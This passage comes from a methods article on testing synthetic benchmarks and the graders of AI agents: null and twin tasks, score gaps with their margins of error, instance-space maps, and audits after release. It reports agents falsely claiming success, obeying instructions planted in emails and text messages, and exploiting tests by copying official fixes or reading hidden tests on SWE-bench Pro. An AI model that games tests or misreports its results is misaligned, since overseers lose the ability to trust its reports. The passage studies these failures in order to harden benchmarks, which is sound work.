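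Twins can show that a model is too cautious, but not that it does the task badly. Amazon's Nova Pro committed violations in 23% of its 122 answered runs, about as few as the best models, but it did the task correctly in only 30. In another 64, it committed no violation but did not achieve the goal. Sadon and colleagues could see this only because they also counted correct runs.

Comparing a task with a copy that has nothing planted in it shows how much misbehaviour the planted item adds. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents falsely claimed to have succeeded or to have taken actions in 61.4% of runs with all the hazards present and in 27.4% of runs on the same tasks without hazards. The hazards therefore account for only about half of the first figure.

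Nulls and twins do not separate the planted item from the traces of planting it, which was also the problem with model organisms. A sham version can help with this. For example, a tester who has inserted cheating commands into an agent's logs can insert harmless commands in the same way to see whether a monitor reacts to the cheating or to the insertion.

### 5. Intervene and measure the score gap

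The next step is to remove one suspected regularity at a time and measure how much each method's score changes.

| Change to the generator | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|
| Shuffle columns or answer options | Reading the answer from the order |
| Rescale the variables | Sorting by variance |
| Rename the objects | Listing the eastbound trains by name |
| Change the random seed | Fitting a walking robot to one fixed episode |
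| Move the answer | Drifting towards the centre of the search range |

Some of these changes have large effects. Gevers and colleagues cite a study in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions lowered performance by 85%. In another, small changes moved models up or down eight ranks on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Gevers and colleagues also warn that changing a task's surface without changing its logic or correct answer can be hard. It helps to run a reference method that doesn't use the suspected shortcut, such as an exact solver. If its score drops too, the altered tasks may be harder.

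The gap also needs a margin of error, which Gevers and colleagues find that most reports of benchmark results leave out. Suppose a model solves 80% of 400 instances with the shortcut available and 70% of 400 other instances without it. The gap and its 95% margin are

$$0.10\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\cdot 0.2}{400}+\frac{0.7\cdot 0.3}{400}}=0.10\pm 0.06.$$

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. Halving the margin takes four times as many instances. Using the same 400 tasks in both versions can reduce the margin with fewer instances. If the model solves 60 of them only with the shortcut and 20 only without it, the gap is still 0.10, but the margin shrinks to about 0.04.

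Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that each of the two sets of 400 separate instances contains ten from each of 40 templates, and that results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The margin then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3, to 0.14, so a gap of 0.10 could be due to chance. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole families of variants instead of single runs. The pass rate fell by an average of 38.2 points from the versions without hazards to those with all of them, with a 95% interval from 36.4 to 40.1.

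### 6. Repeat with independently built generators

A margin of error of this kind describes what would happen with more instances from the same generator. It says nothing about another generator for the same capability, because every new instance comes from the same rules. Suppose that the true gap varies between reasonable generators with a standard deviation *τ*. With *K* generators and *n* instances per generator in each version, the standard error of the average gap is

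$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}},$$

where *σ*² is the sampling variance for one instance per version, or 0.37 in the example with separate instances. If *τ* is 0.08, one generator with 400 instances gives a standard error of 0.086. A million instances lower it only to 0.080, while four generators with 100 instances each give 0.050. And a tester with only one generator can't estimate *τ* at all.

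The formula treats the generators as a random sample, but researchers copy each other's settings, as they did with the range of weights in causal discovery. Two generators built from the same template provide little more evidence than one.

Rahul and colleagues used three generators to make null data from Llama 3 8B's answers. The generators differ in how they compute the attribute effects and in whether they flip the signs of the leftovers or shuffle them between people. With all three, their method raised a false alarm in 2.6% to 5.6% of datasets, close to its 5% target. This is reassuring, but all three generators start from the same answers, and two of them flip signs, as the method's own significance test does.

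The effects they planted mattered more. The table compares the share of planted effects that their method found with the shares found by two other methods. One tests each questionnaire item separately, and the other is the common criterion with its significance test repaired.

| Planted effect | Rahul and colleagues' method | Rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from real answers | 84.4% | 75.6% | Item by item |
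| All in a single item | 53.1% | 97.1% | Item by item |
| In the same direction as the attribute effects combined | 38% | 43% | Common criterion |
| At a right angle to that direction | 53% | 0% | Common criterion |

Each rival method finds more effects under one kind of planting and fewer under the other. The item-by-item test reaches 97.1%, but only about half of its flags are correct. Rahul and colleagues point out that the pattern from real answers favours their method, which selected the combinations in it.

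Instance space analysis, which the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed for testing algorithms, can help a tester find kinds of instance that are missing from every generator. Comparing the generators' results doesn't identify these gaps. The tester computes features of every instance, such as the density of links in a graph, and projects them onto a two-dimensional map. The projection places instances with similar features close together and, as far as possible, separates those that are easy for an algorithm from those that are hard. The map shows which areas a generator fills, where real instances lie, and which areas could contain instances but are empty. The tester can then evolve new instances towards an empty area. The map can also show where each algorithm does well.

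In causal discovery, datasets can be mapped using only two features, varsortability and R²-sortability. The standard generator produces datasets that score high on both. None of the three real datasets described earlier does. The Causal Chamber data score high only on varsortability, and the protein and river-flow data score high only on R²-sortability. The comparison is approximate because the measures for time series differ slightly. A map can reveal gaps only in the features that the tester computes, so two datasets at the same point may still differ in some way that matters.

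### 7. Test the grader on runs with known outcomes

A scoring program needs its own test cases. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tested its grader on 21 runs by a scripted agent, with faults chosen in advance, and the grader classified all 21 correctly across seven kinds of failure. Even if these runs were a random sample, 21 correct results would be consistent with an error rate of up to 13%. But the researchers wrote the runs with the grader's categories in mind, and real agents can fail in ways that nobody scripted.

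A case from the same benchmark shows how a grader can miss harm. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment returned an error that didn't show whether the money had gone through, and in one run the agent paid again without checking, so the coworker received $400. AppWorld's original scoring program passed the run on all eleven requirements because it checked who had been paid and that each payment was $200, but not whether anyone had been paid twice. The researchers' additional grader caught the duplicate.

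A grader can also detect a behaviour correctly but attribute it to the wrong cause. In runs where the agent read another person's request to change the task, the grader flagged it for obeying the request 47.6% of the time. The grader also did this in 7.1% of runs where the agent never saw the request, because an agent can pay the wrong person for other reasons.

Sadon and colleagues let code flag suspicious runs and had a person read every flagged run. This removes false alarms but can't find violations that the code missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would help estimate how many there are. If a sample of 100 contained no violations, the rate among all unflagged runs would probably be below 3%.

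When people provide the reference labels, testers should also check how well those people agree. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether agents had earned their passes. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 34 (87%) about whether the pass was legitimate. Their reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 83% of runs by chance. With three categories instead of two, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated verdict matched their label on all 31. This comparison left out the eight runs they disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

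### 8. Anchor the generator to real data

To tie a generator to real data, testers can compare the features of its instances with those of real ones, as in the causal discovery map. They can also start from real data and plant only the effect under test, as Rahul and colleagues did with the models' answers. The data then keep the real distribution of answers and the real differences between groups, which a generator written from scratch would have to reproduce.

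The tester should then check whether the results hold on data where nothing was planted. On the unaltered answers of 13 open models, Rahul and colleagues' method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations and the common criterion flagged 52, but only about nine were flagged by both. Nobody knows which of these flags are correct. To check their main finding, a combination effect of gender identity and sexual orientation, Rahul and colleagues changed only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions. The effect appeared again in all 13 models. But only about half of all flagged combinations were flagged again with a fresh sample of personas, and some effects changed direction when they reworded the questions.

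An average over generated instances may be a poor guide to actual use unless it reflects how often each kind of instance occurs in practice. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents lost 3.6% of their successes when an outsider planted instructions in an email and 24.3% when the instructions were in a text message. The average loss would be about 6% with nine emails for every text message, but about 22% with the proportions reversed. The tasks also differed between the two groups, so the medium may not explain the whole difference.

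Anchoring can also preserve mistakes. If a real dataset has a quirk that reveals the answer, a generator fitted to it will reproduce the quirk. Sadon and colleagues rebuilt seven tasks from failures they had seen in earlier runs, which makes the tasks realistic but leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

### 9. Audit after release, repair and retest

A loophole that no current agent uses may matter for later agents. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the run doesn't demonstrate the intended capability, and a violation if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the test in a way that affected its grade. One agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file. Its pass was unearned but not a violation, because the scoring program had failed to enforce a requirement.

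On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history. The share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the fall comes from counting only passed tasks, because an agent that stops copying a fix may fail the task. However, on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rates were still 67% and 11%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet may have differed between the runs.

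Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and tested each repair in two ways. They replayed the old exploit to see whether it still worked, then let agents attempt the repaired task afresh. The second test matters because agents can find another route to the same information. In one programming task, an early repair blocked access to the version history, and the replayed exploit failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the task's files, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the researchers deleted the copy, no fresh attempt reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

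A few clean attempts are weak evidence that every route is closed. If agents use a remaining route in one attempt out of seven, a tester needs 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Fresh attempts also show whether an honest solution is still possible. In another task, agents had to reconstruct the description of a robot, but three models had downloaded it from different websites. Luo and colleagues blocked all internet access instead of individual addresses. Only one of nine fresh attempts by the three models then succeeded. The repaired task may be a good test, but its scores are no longer comparable with the old ones, so it needs a new version number.

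### What the checks leave out

Each check detects only the kind of structure it was designed for, so an instance that passes all nine may still have other regularities. In causal discovery, for example, the variance baseline could not have detected the pattern in *R*² that remained after standardising.

Testers can make the search for flaws less dependent on their own ideas. They can train a general classifier on only part of the input, as Hu and colleagues did with RAVEN's answer options, and check whether it beats guessing. They can also have an agent attack the benchmark. In Luo and colleagues' method, one agent looks for exploits, a second repairs the scoring program, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a programming benchmark, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to 0%. But that result applies only to that attacker and the effort it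 was allowed, and a more capable agent may find an exploit it missed.
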